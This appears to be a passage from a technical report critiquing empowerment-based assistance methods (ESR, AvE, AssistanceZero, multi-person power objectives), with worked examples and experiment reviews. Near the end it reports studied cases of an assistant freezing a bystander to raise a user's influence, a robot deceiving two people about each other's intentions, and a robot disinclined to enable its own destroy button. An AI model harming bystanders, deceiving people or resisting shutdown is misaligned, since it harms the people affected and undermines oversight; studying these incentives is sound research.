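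This guarantees that a person whose choice carries 0.1 nats about her goal does better than chance by at least 0.05 if β = 2, and by 0.01 if β = 10. The floor is much lower than the theorem's, but it measures what she gains by choosing instead of acting at random. (The bound and its proof are this report's own, and they don't repair the rest of the theorem.)

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove a related result for ordinary empowerment, the maximum over all ways of acting. They measure a person's power by how likely she is to attain each of many possible goals. Suppose she makes one choice, any of N outcomes could be her goal, and she always takes the best action for it. In the simplest version of their measure, her power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of her chances of success over all N goals. They prove that her power is at least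 as large as her empowerment, so if her empowerment is E bits, her average chance of success is at least 2^E/N.

For example, take two doors that each lead to the intended room nine times in ten. Her empowerment is 0.53 bits, so the result guarantees an average success rate of at least 72%. The actual rate is 90%. But if she picks doors at random, she succeeds only half the time, while her empowerment is still 0.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham point out that the inequality breaks for people who are not fully rational, because empowerment takes no account of how people actually choose. (The conversion to success rates is this report's own.)

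### What the long horizon does to influence

The theorem holds only for γ close enough to 1, but influence can disappear as γ approaches 1. The total reward is fixed, so a longer horizon leaves less reward for each moment, and a Boltzmann-rational person has less and less reason to prefer one action to another.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two rooms, and only the left room is worth anything to her. With β = 2 and γ = 0.99, she goes left just 50.5% of the time. As γ rises, ESR also samples states further ahead. She makes many more choices before reaching them, so her present action is less useful for predicting where she will be. The results below are averaged over everything she might want.

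| γ | Total influence | Theorem's floor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 nats | 0.096 | about 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 nats | 0.030 | about 0.5 |

The inequality holds, but she would get about 0.5 by flipping a coin. In any finite environment where she can always get from any state to any other while the assistant's behaviour stays fixed, her influence likewise tends to zero as γ approaches 1, but her average reward doesn't. The theorem is therefore true there, but it doesn't imply that influence helped her.

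Influence can persist over a long horizon if choices have permanent consequences. Suppose a person can wait in a hallway or enter one of two rooms that lock behind her. Her influence approaches 0.69 nats as the horizon grows. But reward is at most 1, so with β = 1 the theorem's inequality would cap her influence at 0.135 nats. The inequality therefore fails in this example.

Whether this case counts against the theorem depends on how one reads the assumption that every state is reachable. As printed, it can mean reachable from the starting state, which is true of both rooms. The proof uses a stronger condition, that the distant future doesn't depend on where the person is now. That excludes the locked rooms, along with every other irreversible decision. (These arguments and figures are this report's own.)

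In the gridworld, Myers and colleagues trained the assistant with γ = 0.9, far from the limit. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect ESR to help, and the evidence for the method comes mainly from its experiments.

### People who are easy to predict

Ellis and colleagues note that a person's influence can't exceed the entropy of her next action. If she always walks to the same door, an assistant that trains only with her measures no influence and has no incentive to unjam the door.

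The theorem doesn't rule this out. If she has no influence, the lower bound on her reward is 0, so her actual reward could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The remedy is again to train with a variety of goals, as Myers and colleagues' framework assumes. The assistant can then learn to keep every door working, including the one a predictable person needs.

Rarely used options still count for little. Myers and colleagues obscure this in Remark 3.1, where they equate mutual information with the largest distance from the average future instead of the weighted average distance. With two working doors, the largest distance and the mutual information move in opposite directions as her habit grows stronger:

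| How often she uses the right-hand door | Largest distance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |
| 1 time in 10 | 2.303 nats | 0.325 nats |
| 1 time in 100 | 4.605 nats | 0.056 nats |

If the remark were correct, an assistant would work hardest to protect the doors that she almost never uses. In fact, letting the right-hand door jam in the last case costs it only 0.056 nats at that moment. This makes sense if she has no use for the door, but a fire exit is also a door that people almost never use. (The figures are this report's own.)

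### Predicting an outcome without causing it

Mutual information measures how well an action predicts the future, and an action can predict something without causing it. For example, a person takes an umbrella when the forecast predicts rain. Someone who sees her take it can predict rain, so her action shares information with the weather, which she doesn't control. If an assistant gave her more accurate forecasts, her measured influence over the weather would rise.

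If the forecast were part of the state she shares with the assistant, the umbrella would reveal nothing new about the rain, and the false influence would disappear. But her goal is never part of the state, so an action that reveals it can still predict outcomes that the action doesn't cause. Suppose she touches the left wall whenever she plans to enter the left room. Touching the wall changes nothing, but it can carry a full bit of information about where she will be later.

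Lemma B.1 relies on this kind of connection. Its proof assumes that, once the goal is known, her present action has no further bearing on the distant future. Her action predicts that future only because it reveals a goal that she will keep acting on for a long time. So in the theorem's limit, none of the measured influence comes from the lasting effects of the action itself.

Such information can still be useful to an assistant. Touching the wall predicts where she ends up only because she can later enter the room she wants. If both doors led to the same corridor, the gesture would predict nothing, so the assistant has a reason to keep the rooms separate. The measure fails when something other than the person's own actions produces the outcome, as with the rain. One could test for this by having someone else choose her action at random. The umbrella would then no longer predict the weather,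 but a working door would still lead to its room. Ordinary empowerment already includes this test because it is calculated over every way of choosing actions, whatever the person wants or knows.

### Commitments that narrow a person's options

People often choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues say the main risk of maximising empowerment may be that it conflicts with a goal that limits what else the person can do. Their example is a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason.

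Suppose the decision lowers the parents' measured influence from 3 bits a year to 1. With γ = 0.9 per year, the discounted loss adds up to 20 bits (this report's arithmetic). Being free to make the decision adds at most 1 bit in the year they make it. Raising a child also brings new choices, but the objective counts these by how much information they carry, not how much they matter to the parents. Unless the new choices make up the difference, the assistant gets more reward by obstructing the decision.

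Myers and colleagues offer no specific remedy. They argue that effective empowerment measures what people actually do, so it helps them reach the states they want rather than every possible state. This helps if the parents never used the options they gave up. If they used to travel widely and would now rather have a child, the objective still counts the change as a loss. The theorem doesn't resolve this either. It averages over all goals, so losses for people who want something else can offset a gain for people who want children, and its proof excludes permanent choices.

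Heitzig and Potham analyse irreversible choices with their own measure of power. In their model, a person orders a robot to do A or B, and sometimes gives the wrong order by mistake. The robot asks for confirmation because acting removes her chance to change her mind. It eventually obeys, since otherwise she could never reach her goal. With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is to ask once. By their formula, her discounted chance of getting what she wanted is then 0.96, versus 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately (this report's calculation). They expect an assistant using Myers and colleagues' discounted measure would obey right away, because that measure doesn't account for mistakes.

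This is consistent with the worry about the child, because the model ends when the robot obeys. The person has no later options to lose, and the robot considers only her power at the moment she gives the order. A robot that also gave weight to her future power would have to count the options she loses by making a commitment, and would face the same conflict as ESR.

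## Testing ESR with simulated people in a gridworld and a cooking game

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues tested ESR in two environments from earlier research, a gridworld in which blocks get in a person's way and the cooking game Overcooked. A program played the person in both. They compared ESR mainly with AvE, the 2020 method whose gridworld they borrowed.

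### How AvE measures control

An AvE assistant learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}(s_h),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The first term covers anything that doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second is an estimate of the person's empowerment in her current state, and the number $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much it counts.

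In a gridworld, Du and colleagues estimate empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves, counting the distinct final states of the person and the blocks, and taking the logarithm of that count. A person with a block on every side ends up in the same square every time, so the count is 1 and the logarithm is 0. If the assistant moves one block so that the person can reach 12 squares, the estimate rises to log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits (this report's example). Because the simulated moves are random, the person's habits don't affect the estimate, unlike in ESR.

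Counting doesn't work when positions are continuous, because no two simulated paths end in exactly the same place. In that case, Du and colleagues use the variance of the final states, which is much faster to compute but can rank situations differently. Suppose, to use this report's own example, that one situation lets a person reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line, and another lets her reach all 11 whole-number positions from 0 to 10. If every reachable position is equally likely, the variance is 25 in the first case and 10 in the second, although the first gives her only 1 bit of choice and the second gives her about 3.5. Random disturbances also increase the variance without giving her any control, so Du and colleagues have to assume that the noise is small and about the same everywhere.

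### Freeing a trapped person

In the original gridworld, blocks trap the simulated person either in a corner (two blocks) or in the centre of the board (four blocks). The blocks are too heavy for her to move, but the assistant can push one into any free neighbouring square. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not her goal. The person is greedy, meaning she always tries to move closer to the goal. A trial fails if she hasn't reached it after 1,000 steps.

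Du and colleagues compared AvE with goal inference, in which the assistant infers from the person's moves which goal on a list of candidates is hers. They also included an assistant that knows the goal. They ran 100 trials with random goals and averaged the number of steps over successful trials only.

| Assistant | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, centre | Steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
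| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| AvE, counting final states | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| AvE, variance of final states | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

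Goal inference always succeeds and is faster than AvE when its list of goals is short and correct. When the list is wrong or very long, it often fails because the assistant pushes a block onto the true goal. The person then waits in the next square, the assistant learns nothing new from her waiting, and both stay stuck forever. AvE doesn't use a list of goals. When it counts final states, it frees her every time, but from the centre she takes about two and a half times as many steps as with an assistant that knows the goal.

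The loop depends partly on the simulated person's behaviour. A real person with a block on her goal would probably pace around it, push at it or complain, and any of these could help the assistant correct its guess. The 50% success rate therefore likely understates how well goal inference would do with real people.

### AvE with real people

Du and colleagues also tested AvE with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A program called the copilot could override the player's controls. It had access to the player's last 20 inputs but not to the flags' location. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also received a bonus for the variance of the lander's possible final positions. The copilots kept learning during play, and Du and colleagues varied which one came first to control for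 practice.

Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the copilot that had the bonus (p < 0.0001). They also rated it higher for making parts of the task easier, 6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale. They felt more in control with it, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right place, and the influence bonus had a weight of only 0.001, so this doesn't test whether influence can completely replace reward. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. A craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground, so putting too much weight on the player's options gives the copilot a reason to keep the craft in the air.

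### More blocks on the board

Myers and colleagues tested ESR on boards with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks, repeating each training run with 20 random seeds. One illustration shows 10 blocks on a five-by-five board, where they fill 40% of the squares. Every board has just one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* later added a bystander.

With 2 blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar reward, but AvE learned faster. On the harder boards, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest board, even though the goal-inference assistant had a model of the environment, which ESR doesn't need. Myers and colleagues report learning curves but not final scores, so the size of ESR's lead is hard to state precisely.

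An assistant that had simply failed to learn should do about as well as a random one. AvE did worse, so it must have got in the person's way. It may settle on an arrangement of blocks that leaves a lot of open space but covers the goal. If it arranges 10 blocks without regard to the goal on a 25-square board, with the person occupying one square, a block will cover the goal 42% of the time. With 2 blocks, the figure is 8%. A random assistant covers the goal too, but it soon moves the block away again. This explanation and the figures are this report's own, and nobody appears to have tested the explanation. Du and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale, where their variance measure occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

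The result is still surprising, because AvE freed a person from four blocks in all of Du and colleagues' trials. The two papers may have used different versions of AvE, which could partly explain the difference. Myers and colleagues describe AvE as measuring variance, but they don't say whether their gridworld comparison uses variance or the count of final states, which did better in the original tests.

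They also don't say how their simulated person chooses her moves. They took the benchmark from Du and colleagues, whose person is greedy, so theirs may be too. This matters more for ESR than for AvE, because ESR measures no influence for a fully predictable person. A greedy person is unpredictable only if her goal varies or if she breaks ties between equally good moves at random. For example, if she starts in the centre and her goal is equally likely to lie straight up, down, left or right, her first move carries up to 2 bits of information, but it carries none if the goal is always to the left.

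### Overcooked

In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and earn points by preparing dishes. The person picks up ingredients and cooks them, and the assistant moves ingredients and dishes. The assistant observes the kitchen as an image. A program plays the person. Laidlaw and Dragan trained it for earlier research to imitate recorded human play, a technique called *behaviour cloning*.

Myers and colleagues describe two of the three kitchens. In Cramped Room, the players have to pass things through a narrow space, and in Coordination Ring, they pass them around a ring-shaped kitchen. The third, Asymmetric Advantages, appears only in the results. The table below gives the scores, and its last column is this report's own calculation.

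| Kitchen | ESR | Random | Reward inference | AvE | ESR compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 59.36 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | +21% |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 6.02 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | +40% |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 69.26 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | +32% |

ESR has the highest score in every kitchen. Its largest percentage gain over random is in Coordination Ring, where no assistant scores well, but this is also its smallest gain in points (2.4, compared with 22 in Cramped Room).

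Myers and colleagues don't define the ± figures in this table. In their gridworld curves, the margins are one standard error, which measures how uncertain an average is. If the same applies here, ESR's lead over random is 2.4 standard errors in Asymmetric Advantages, 3.4 in Coordination Ring and 5.4 in Cramped Room (this report's arithmetic). The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this, because the random assistant's scores have no margin. The lead in Cramped Room is the most convincing, both because of its size relative to the error and because the scores are averaged over 15 seeds, compared with only 5 for Coordination Ring and an unreported number for Asymmetric Advantages.

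AvE scores below random in all three kitchens, by 93% in Cramped Room, 5% in Coordination Ring and 38% in the third. The 5% gap is well within the margin of error. A likely reason for the low scores is that random actions seldom produce a finished dish. They mostly change where the person stands and what she is holding, so an assistant that maximises the spread of random outcomes may do little to help her cook. Myers and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

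### A weak opponent for ESR

The reward-inference assistant is the most important comparison for the argument against inferring rewards, but it barely works. It scores about the same as random in two kitchens and 43% below random in Cramped Room.

Myers and colleagues built it with IQ-Learn, a method that Garg and colleagues published in 2021. IQ-Learn first learns a Q-function from recorded behaviour, which gives the total reward a person can expect after each action. It then works out the reward for a single step by subtracting what she can still expect afterwards:

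$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where V(s′) is the expected total from the next state. If Q is 10, V is also 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward for the step is 1. A 5% overestimate of Q alone would raise it to 1.5. The reward is a small difference between two large numbers, just as it is in ESR, so this approach is also sensitive to small errors. (The example is this report's own.)

The cooking game should suit reward inference quite well, because the person's goal of finishing dishes doesn't vary much. In Du and colleagues' gridworld, goal inference worked best when the list of possible goals was short and correct. The reward-inference assistant still did worse than random in the cooking game, probably more because of how this particular baseline works than because of a problem with reward inference in general. The assistant might have learned an inaccurate reward, or learned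 a reasonable one and failed to act on it, but the scores don't show which.

It would have helped to compare ESR with two other assistants. One is an assistant trained on the true score, like the one that knew the goal in Du and colleagues' tests. ESR adds 22 points to the random score in Cramped Room, which would be 86% of the possible improvement if a fully informed assistant scored 95, but only 17% if it scored 200 (both scores are hypothetical). The other is an assistant that stands still. A random partner can block a narrow kitchen or put things in the wrong place, so beating it doesn't prove that the person is better off with ESR than with a partner who does nothing.

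Myers and colleagues acknowledge that no real person took part. They also report no test with a simulated player other than the one the assistant trained with. An assistant can learn to fit one partner's quirks, and a program that imitates people has quirks of its own. For example, a small mistake can take the program into a situation that its training data doesn't cover, where it makes further mistakes.

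### Following the person to the pot

Myers and colleagues report that an ESR assistant in Coordination Ring learned to wait until the person put an onion in the empty pot and then add one to the same pot, instead of topping up the other pot, which was nearly full.

This fits ESR's objective. If the assistant always topped up the fuller pot, the person's choice would have less effect on which pot filled up next. When the assistant follows her by adding a second onion to the pot she chose, an observer who sees her choice can predict more about what will happen in the kitchen.

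It might also be what she wants, for instance if she has a reason to start a new dish. But if she wants to serve something quickly, filling the nearly full pot would probably be better. And if she chose the empty pot by mistake, the assistant has made the mistake worse. Myers and colleagues show one example and don't report how often the assistant behaves this way or whether doing so raises the score.

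### Reward inference after 2024

Myers and colleagues published these results at NeurIPS in 2024, and reward-inferring assistants have improved since. AssistanceZero, a reward-inferring assistant from 2025 that helps build houses in a Minecraft-like world, is much stronger than the one they compared with ESR.

It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating possible moves. That kind of search requires knowing what each move leads to and what it is worth. An assistant knows neither, because both depend on a person whose goal it can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict the person's next action and, for every location in the world, which type of block belongs there in the finished house. The search then tries out possible actions against these predictions. A block that is 80% likely to be right is worth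 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, since a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1. A block that is only 30% likely to be right is worth −0.4, so the assistant has a reason to wait and watch. (The percentages are this report's own.)

In simulation, the assistant built about 27% of the house. When the person broke a block the assistant had misplaced, the assistant learned from the correction and removed other wrong blocks.

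Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. After a practice build, each person built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated an expert helper, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. ESR has no comparable result with real people.

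One failure in the same research is directly relevant to the weak baseline in Overcooked. PPO, a standard algorithm, failed to produce a helpful assistant even though it used the true reward during training. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. A correct reward can therefore still produce a useless assistant if the learning algorithm can't handle an unknown goal. If a comparison changes both the objective and the algorithm, we can't tell which one made the difference.

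The quality of the simulated person mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight of them and compared them with real players:

| Builder working alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 95% |
| Imitation of people | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 75% | 91% |
| Reward maximiser trained with PPO | 99% | 100% |

The pure imitation, the same kind of program as the simulated person in ESR's cooking tests, was much slower than real people. The reward maximisers were much faster, and the assistants that trained with them did worst when paired with the other simulated people. The best assistants trained with simulated people that both imitated and planned. Laidlaw and colleagues built the imitations from only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

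An ESR assistant also practises with a simulated person, and any unrealistic behaviour by that person affects what the assistant learns about influence. The choice of simulated person is therefore a problem for both approaches.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody can rank ESR and AssistanceZero from these results, because they come from different games, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't include an assistant trained on influence. A fair test would use the same environment for both, train them with the same simulated people, and test them with different people, preferably real ones. It would also include an assistant that knows the goal and a person working alone, to show how much room there was for improvement.

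Both methods should use equally capable learning algorithms. The influence-trained assistant should at least be able to plan ahead by search, which helped AssistanceZero a lot. The two methods can't have equal information, because AssistanceZero learns what houses look like from examples and ESR uses no examples of goals. The test could account for this by varying whether the examples match what people build, much as Du and colleagues varied their lists of goals. People would build the kinds of house shown in the examples in one condition, and something quite different, such as a bridge, in the other. Training for influence should help most in the second condition, where AssistanceZero would expect the wrong goal.

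The result could still depend on the choice of task. In the gridworld, the assistant can only move obstacles, so helping the person is almost the same as increasing her options. In the building game, much of the help is doing part of her work. An assistant that finishes her roof saves her effort but doesn't necessarily increase her influence over what happens next, so ESR might not reward it for helping to build. A convincing comparison would therefore need some tasks in which something blocks the person and others in which she has a lot to do.

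## When the assistant helps one person and another is present

The tests of ESR and AvE described so far each involved one person. In a home or a hospital, a box that an assistant moves out of one person's way can end up in someone else's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a one-page conference abstract about caregiving, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) stated that maximising one person's influence can reduce another's, but gave no numbers. They published the full experiments that November as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. A later version, with a fourth author, is titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

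### A board with a user and a bystander

The experiments use Disempower-Grid, a set of small boards with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square and earn 1 point for reaching it. In most versions, a new goal then appears elsewhere. Neither can walk through a box. The assistant can move boxes but doesn't know where the goals are, and its training reward depends only on the user's influence.

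Both simulated people follow fixed policies while the assistant trains. In the first version, they had learned to reach their goals while the assistant acted at random. In the later version, they follow a standard route-planning algorithm. Neither person can ask the assistant to move a box back.

To estimate a person's influence, the program takes each of their possible first actions and simulates many continuations in which everyone moves at random, recording the square where the person ends up. The estimate is the mutual information between the first action and the final square, with all first actions equally likely, so it ignores the person's habits, as AvE does.

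The simulated assistant moves at random too, so the estimate reflects where the real one has left the boxes but not what it will do next. If an assistant learned to step in front of the bystander whenever he approached a door, his score would barely change. (This is an inference from the published algorithm.)

Disempowerment is a comparison between two assistants:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

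Here $J_B$ is the bystander's influence added up over an episode, with later moments counting for less. $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The first version used a simpler test, counting a layout if the user's influence rose and the bystander's fell between the first five rounds of training and the last five.

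### How one push blocks a hallway

In the main example, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander is in a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes the box on its right. This frees the user, but the box now blocks the way out of the hallway, so the bystander can't leave when he tries. The assistant can pull the box back, but it never does, because that would add nothing to the user's influence. It could have helped her just as much by moving aside without touching the box.

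A simplified version shows why the training reward doesn't prevent this. Suppose each person can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and influence is measured one step ahead. The user can't move until the assistant gets out of her way, which opens one square to her. The bystander stands just inside the hallway's exit and can walk out or go further in.

| What the assistant does | User's influence | Bystander's influence | Sum |
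|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Pushes the box into the exit | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| Moves aside | 0.72 bits | 1.37 bits | 2.09 bits |

An assistant that trains on the user's influence gets the same reward for pushing the box as for moving aside, so which one it learns is a matter of chance or of small side benefits to her. (The example is this report's own.)

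The researchers gave the assistant different abilities in four environments:

| Environment | What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around, push and pull boxes next to it | It blocked the hallway and left the box there |
| Push Adjacent | Walk around and push, but not pull | It helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much |
| Move Any | Move any box by one square, without a body of its own | It disempowered the bystander without ever standing in his way |
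| Move Any and Freeze | Also freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze him more and more often as training went on |

In each environment, assistants were trained on four objectives that did not use anyone's goal, including the user's empowerment. With every objective, the assistant significantly disempowered the bystander in all four example layouts.

The last environment shows that this isn't always an accident of where a box ends up. Nobody rewarded the assistant for freezing the bystander, yet the more it did so, the more influence the user had. A likely reason is that a moving bystander makes the results of her actions less certain. Suppose she either steps into a hallway or stays put, equally often, and he blocks it half the time. Her choice then carries 0.31 bits about where she ends up. If he is frozen somewhere else, it carries 1 bit. (The explanation and figures are this report's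 own.)

### How often it happens

The researchers made 110 variations of the hallway board by moving the goal and a key that a person must collect first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box there. The effect persisted when the user and the bystander had different goals, so it doesn't require them to compete for the same square.

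The 96% figure comes from a single map that the researchers designed by hand. They note that the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can pass through at a time. The later version therefore tests 400 random layouts. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27–56% of them, depending on the condition. With goal inference, the figure was 49–96%.

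Assistants that infer the user's goal can therefore also help one person at another's expense, and on these boards they did so more often than assistants trained on influence. This may be because an assistant trained to give the user many options has to keep many routes open, which the bystander can also use, while an assistant that pursues one goal needs only one clear route. Giving the assistant more abilities didn't consistently increase the harm to the bystander.

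These rates probably overstate how common the problem would be in ordinary rooms. The program that generates the layouts always boxes the user in and puts the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the user has a lot to gain when boxes move and the bystander has a clear route to lose. The definition also counts any loss, so the percentages don't show how much influence the bystander lost.

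The later version includes a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. Trade-off actions raise the user's future influence and lower the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. Under the theorem, the bystander has less influence overall if the trained assistant takes these actions often enough for his losses from them to exceed his gains from everything else.

The printed definitions can count a loss twice, however. Suppose the bystander is locked in. The reference assistant unlocks his door one time in ten, which gives him 20 bits of future influence, so on average he has 2. The trained assistant always unlocks it, then parks a box that helps the user and reduces his 20 bits to 10. By the definitions, unlocking the door gains him 8 bits (10 instead of 2) and the box costs him 10 (10 instead of 20). The theorem would conclude that he lost influence, but he went from 2 bits to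 10. The cost of the box has entered both figures. Evaluating each action as if the reference assistant took over afterwards would fix this. (The counterexample is this report's own and ignores discounting.)

### Rewarding the assistant for both people's influence

An obvious remedy is *joint empowerment*, which trains the assistant on the sum of the two people's influence. In the simplified hallway above, moving aside would then score 2.09 bits and pushing the box 1.44.

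The researchers tested this on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's influence now rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. (An appendix to the first version gives 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, or 48%.) The changes were small. Where his influence rose, it ended 2.08% above its level with a random assistant, and where it didn't, it ended 0.59% below that level.

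The user collected significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only her, and the bystander collected significantly more (p < 0.001 for both). The researchers show the sizes of these differences only in a chart. On the original hallway board, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user received less help there but wasn't harmed.

In their conference abstract, the researchers promised extensions that "enable an assistant to empower one person without harming another". Joint empowerment mostly does that, but the user does worse as a result. The researchers don't isolate the reason, though a bystander who is free to move sometimes blocks the user in a hallway that fits one person, and an assistant that looks after two people has less time for each. The researchers doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant has to know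 what actions each one can take.

A plain sum also ignores who has the influence. Suppose an action raises the user's influence from 3 bits to 4 and lowers the bystander's from 1 bit to 0. The sum is 4 bits before and after, so it gives the assistant no reason to avoid taking away the bystander's last choice.

### Counting the goals each person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for groups of people that does take this into account. It uses the measure of power from their comparison with empowerment, which adds up a person's chances V(g) of reaching each goal g she might have, but now with an exponent on each chance:

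$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, she can reach any of the four outcomes with probability ½. The sum is then 4 × (½)² = 1, and her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

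The robot's reward at each moment combines the power of everyone present:

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

In their experiment, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 and η to 1.1. With ξ = 1, each person adds 1 divided by their effective number of options, and the robot tries to keep the total low. In the example above, 3 bits and 1 bit give ⅛ + ½ = 0.625, while 4 bits and 0 bits give 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625, so the robot leaves the bystander his choice. Setting η above 1 has a similar effect over time, giving more weight to moments when people have little power.

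They chose ξ to protect a person's last bit of power, but the protection isn't absolute. Reducing someone from two options to one adds ½ to the total. Giving one other person any number of options instead of two can't make up for that, because it removes less than ½. But giving two other people five options each instead of two removes 0.3 twice, which is enough. A large enough group of beneficiaries can therefore outweigh one person's last choice. (The arithmetic is this report's own.)

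How evenly the robot divides a resource also depends on how much each share is worth to a person. If each unit of money buys one binary choice, the robot splits four units equally between two people, since ¼ + ¼ is less than 1/16 + 1. But if half of a resource gives a person ¼ bit and all of it gives 1 bit, the robot gives everything to one person, since that scores 1.5, lower than the 1.68 for an equal split.

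### Working the answer out from a model of the world

ESR learns to estimate influence from records of what people did. Heitzig and Potham's robot instead plans with a *world model*, which gives the probability of each possible result for every combination of actions. In a small world where no situation can recur, the robot can work backwards from the possible endings and calculate everyone's power at each earlier step.

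One of their examples has a robot that can do task A or task B and a person who wants one of them. She has two buttons, and the robot can label them and commit to the labels. With ζ = 2 and a person who makes no mistakes, the calculation goes as follows:

- **The robot labels the buttons.** She presses the right one, so each goal has a probability of 1. The sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit.
- **It does A without asking.** She gets A if that is what she wants, but never B. The sum is 1 and her power is 0 bits.
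- **It leaves the buttons unlabelled but responds to them.** She has to guess, so each goal has a probability of ½. The sum is ½ and her power is −1 bit.

The robot therefore labels the buttons. If she sometimes presses the wrong one, labelling is worth it only when she gets it right more than about 71% of the time, because 2 × 0.71² is about 1. Below that, the objective favours doing A without asking her. (The threshold is this report's own calculation.)

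The calculation needs a model of both the world and the people in it. The robot assumes that people act partly from habit and partly by noisily rational choice, and that they prepare for the worst thing the robot hasn't ruled out doing. This last assumption is deliberately unrealistic, to give the robot a reason to make commitments. If the model is wrong, the power estimates will be wrong too. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce a conveniently inaccurate model, which would amount to wishful thinking.

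For larger worlds, they propose learning in two phases: first how people would act for each possible goal, then what the robot should do. They tested this in a gridworld where a locked door separated one person from her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The test included no bystander, so it did not measure how well the formula for combining people works.

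### Why the robot doesn't simply take the best action

The robot maximises its objective *softly*, meaning it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes another. It chooses action a with probability proportional to $(-Q(a))^{-\beta}$, where Q(a) is the action's long-term score, which is always negative. With β = 5, as in the gridworld, an action that scores −1 is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as one that scores −2.

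Heitzig and Potham have the robot choose softly, rather than always take the highest-scoring action, because they think no formula captures everything people mean by power. A robot that maximised their formula too hard could ruin whatever the formula leaves out. But a robot that chooses softly can take a terrible action by chance, and they discuss a case in which one switch destroys the world.

Choosing softly doesn't remove incentives that are part of the objective itself. In another of their examples, two people each decide whether to insist or give way. If both insist, each reaches their goal with probability ⅙. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other succeeds with probability ⅓. If both give way, each succeeds with probability ¾. When they correctly predict each other, one insists and the other gives way. But a robot that can influence their beliefs does better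 by convincing each of them that the other will insist, so that both give way. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1, this raises its reward from −10 to −3.56. The deception gives both people a fair chance, and Heitzig and Potham say that one might defend it, but they also suggest a penalty for false beliefs of this kind.

The robot can also have a reason to protect itself. If it can enable a pause button and a destroy button, it usually enables only the pause button, because a destroyed robot can never help anyone again. In one calculation, a person has 100 effective options with the robot's help and presses the pause button 1% of the time. The robot enables the destroy button only if her chance of pressing it is very low, about one in a thousand, and she would still have at least 92 options without the robot.

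### Whom to empower

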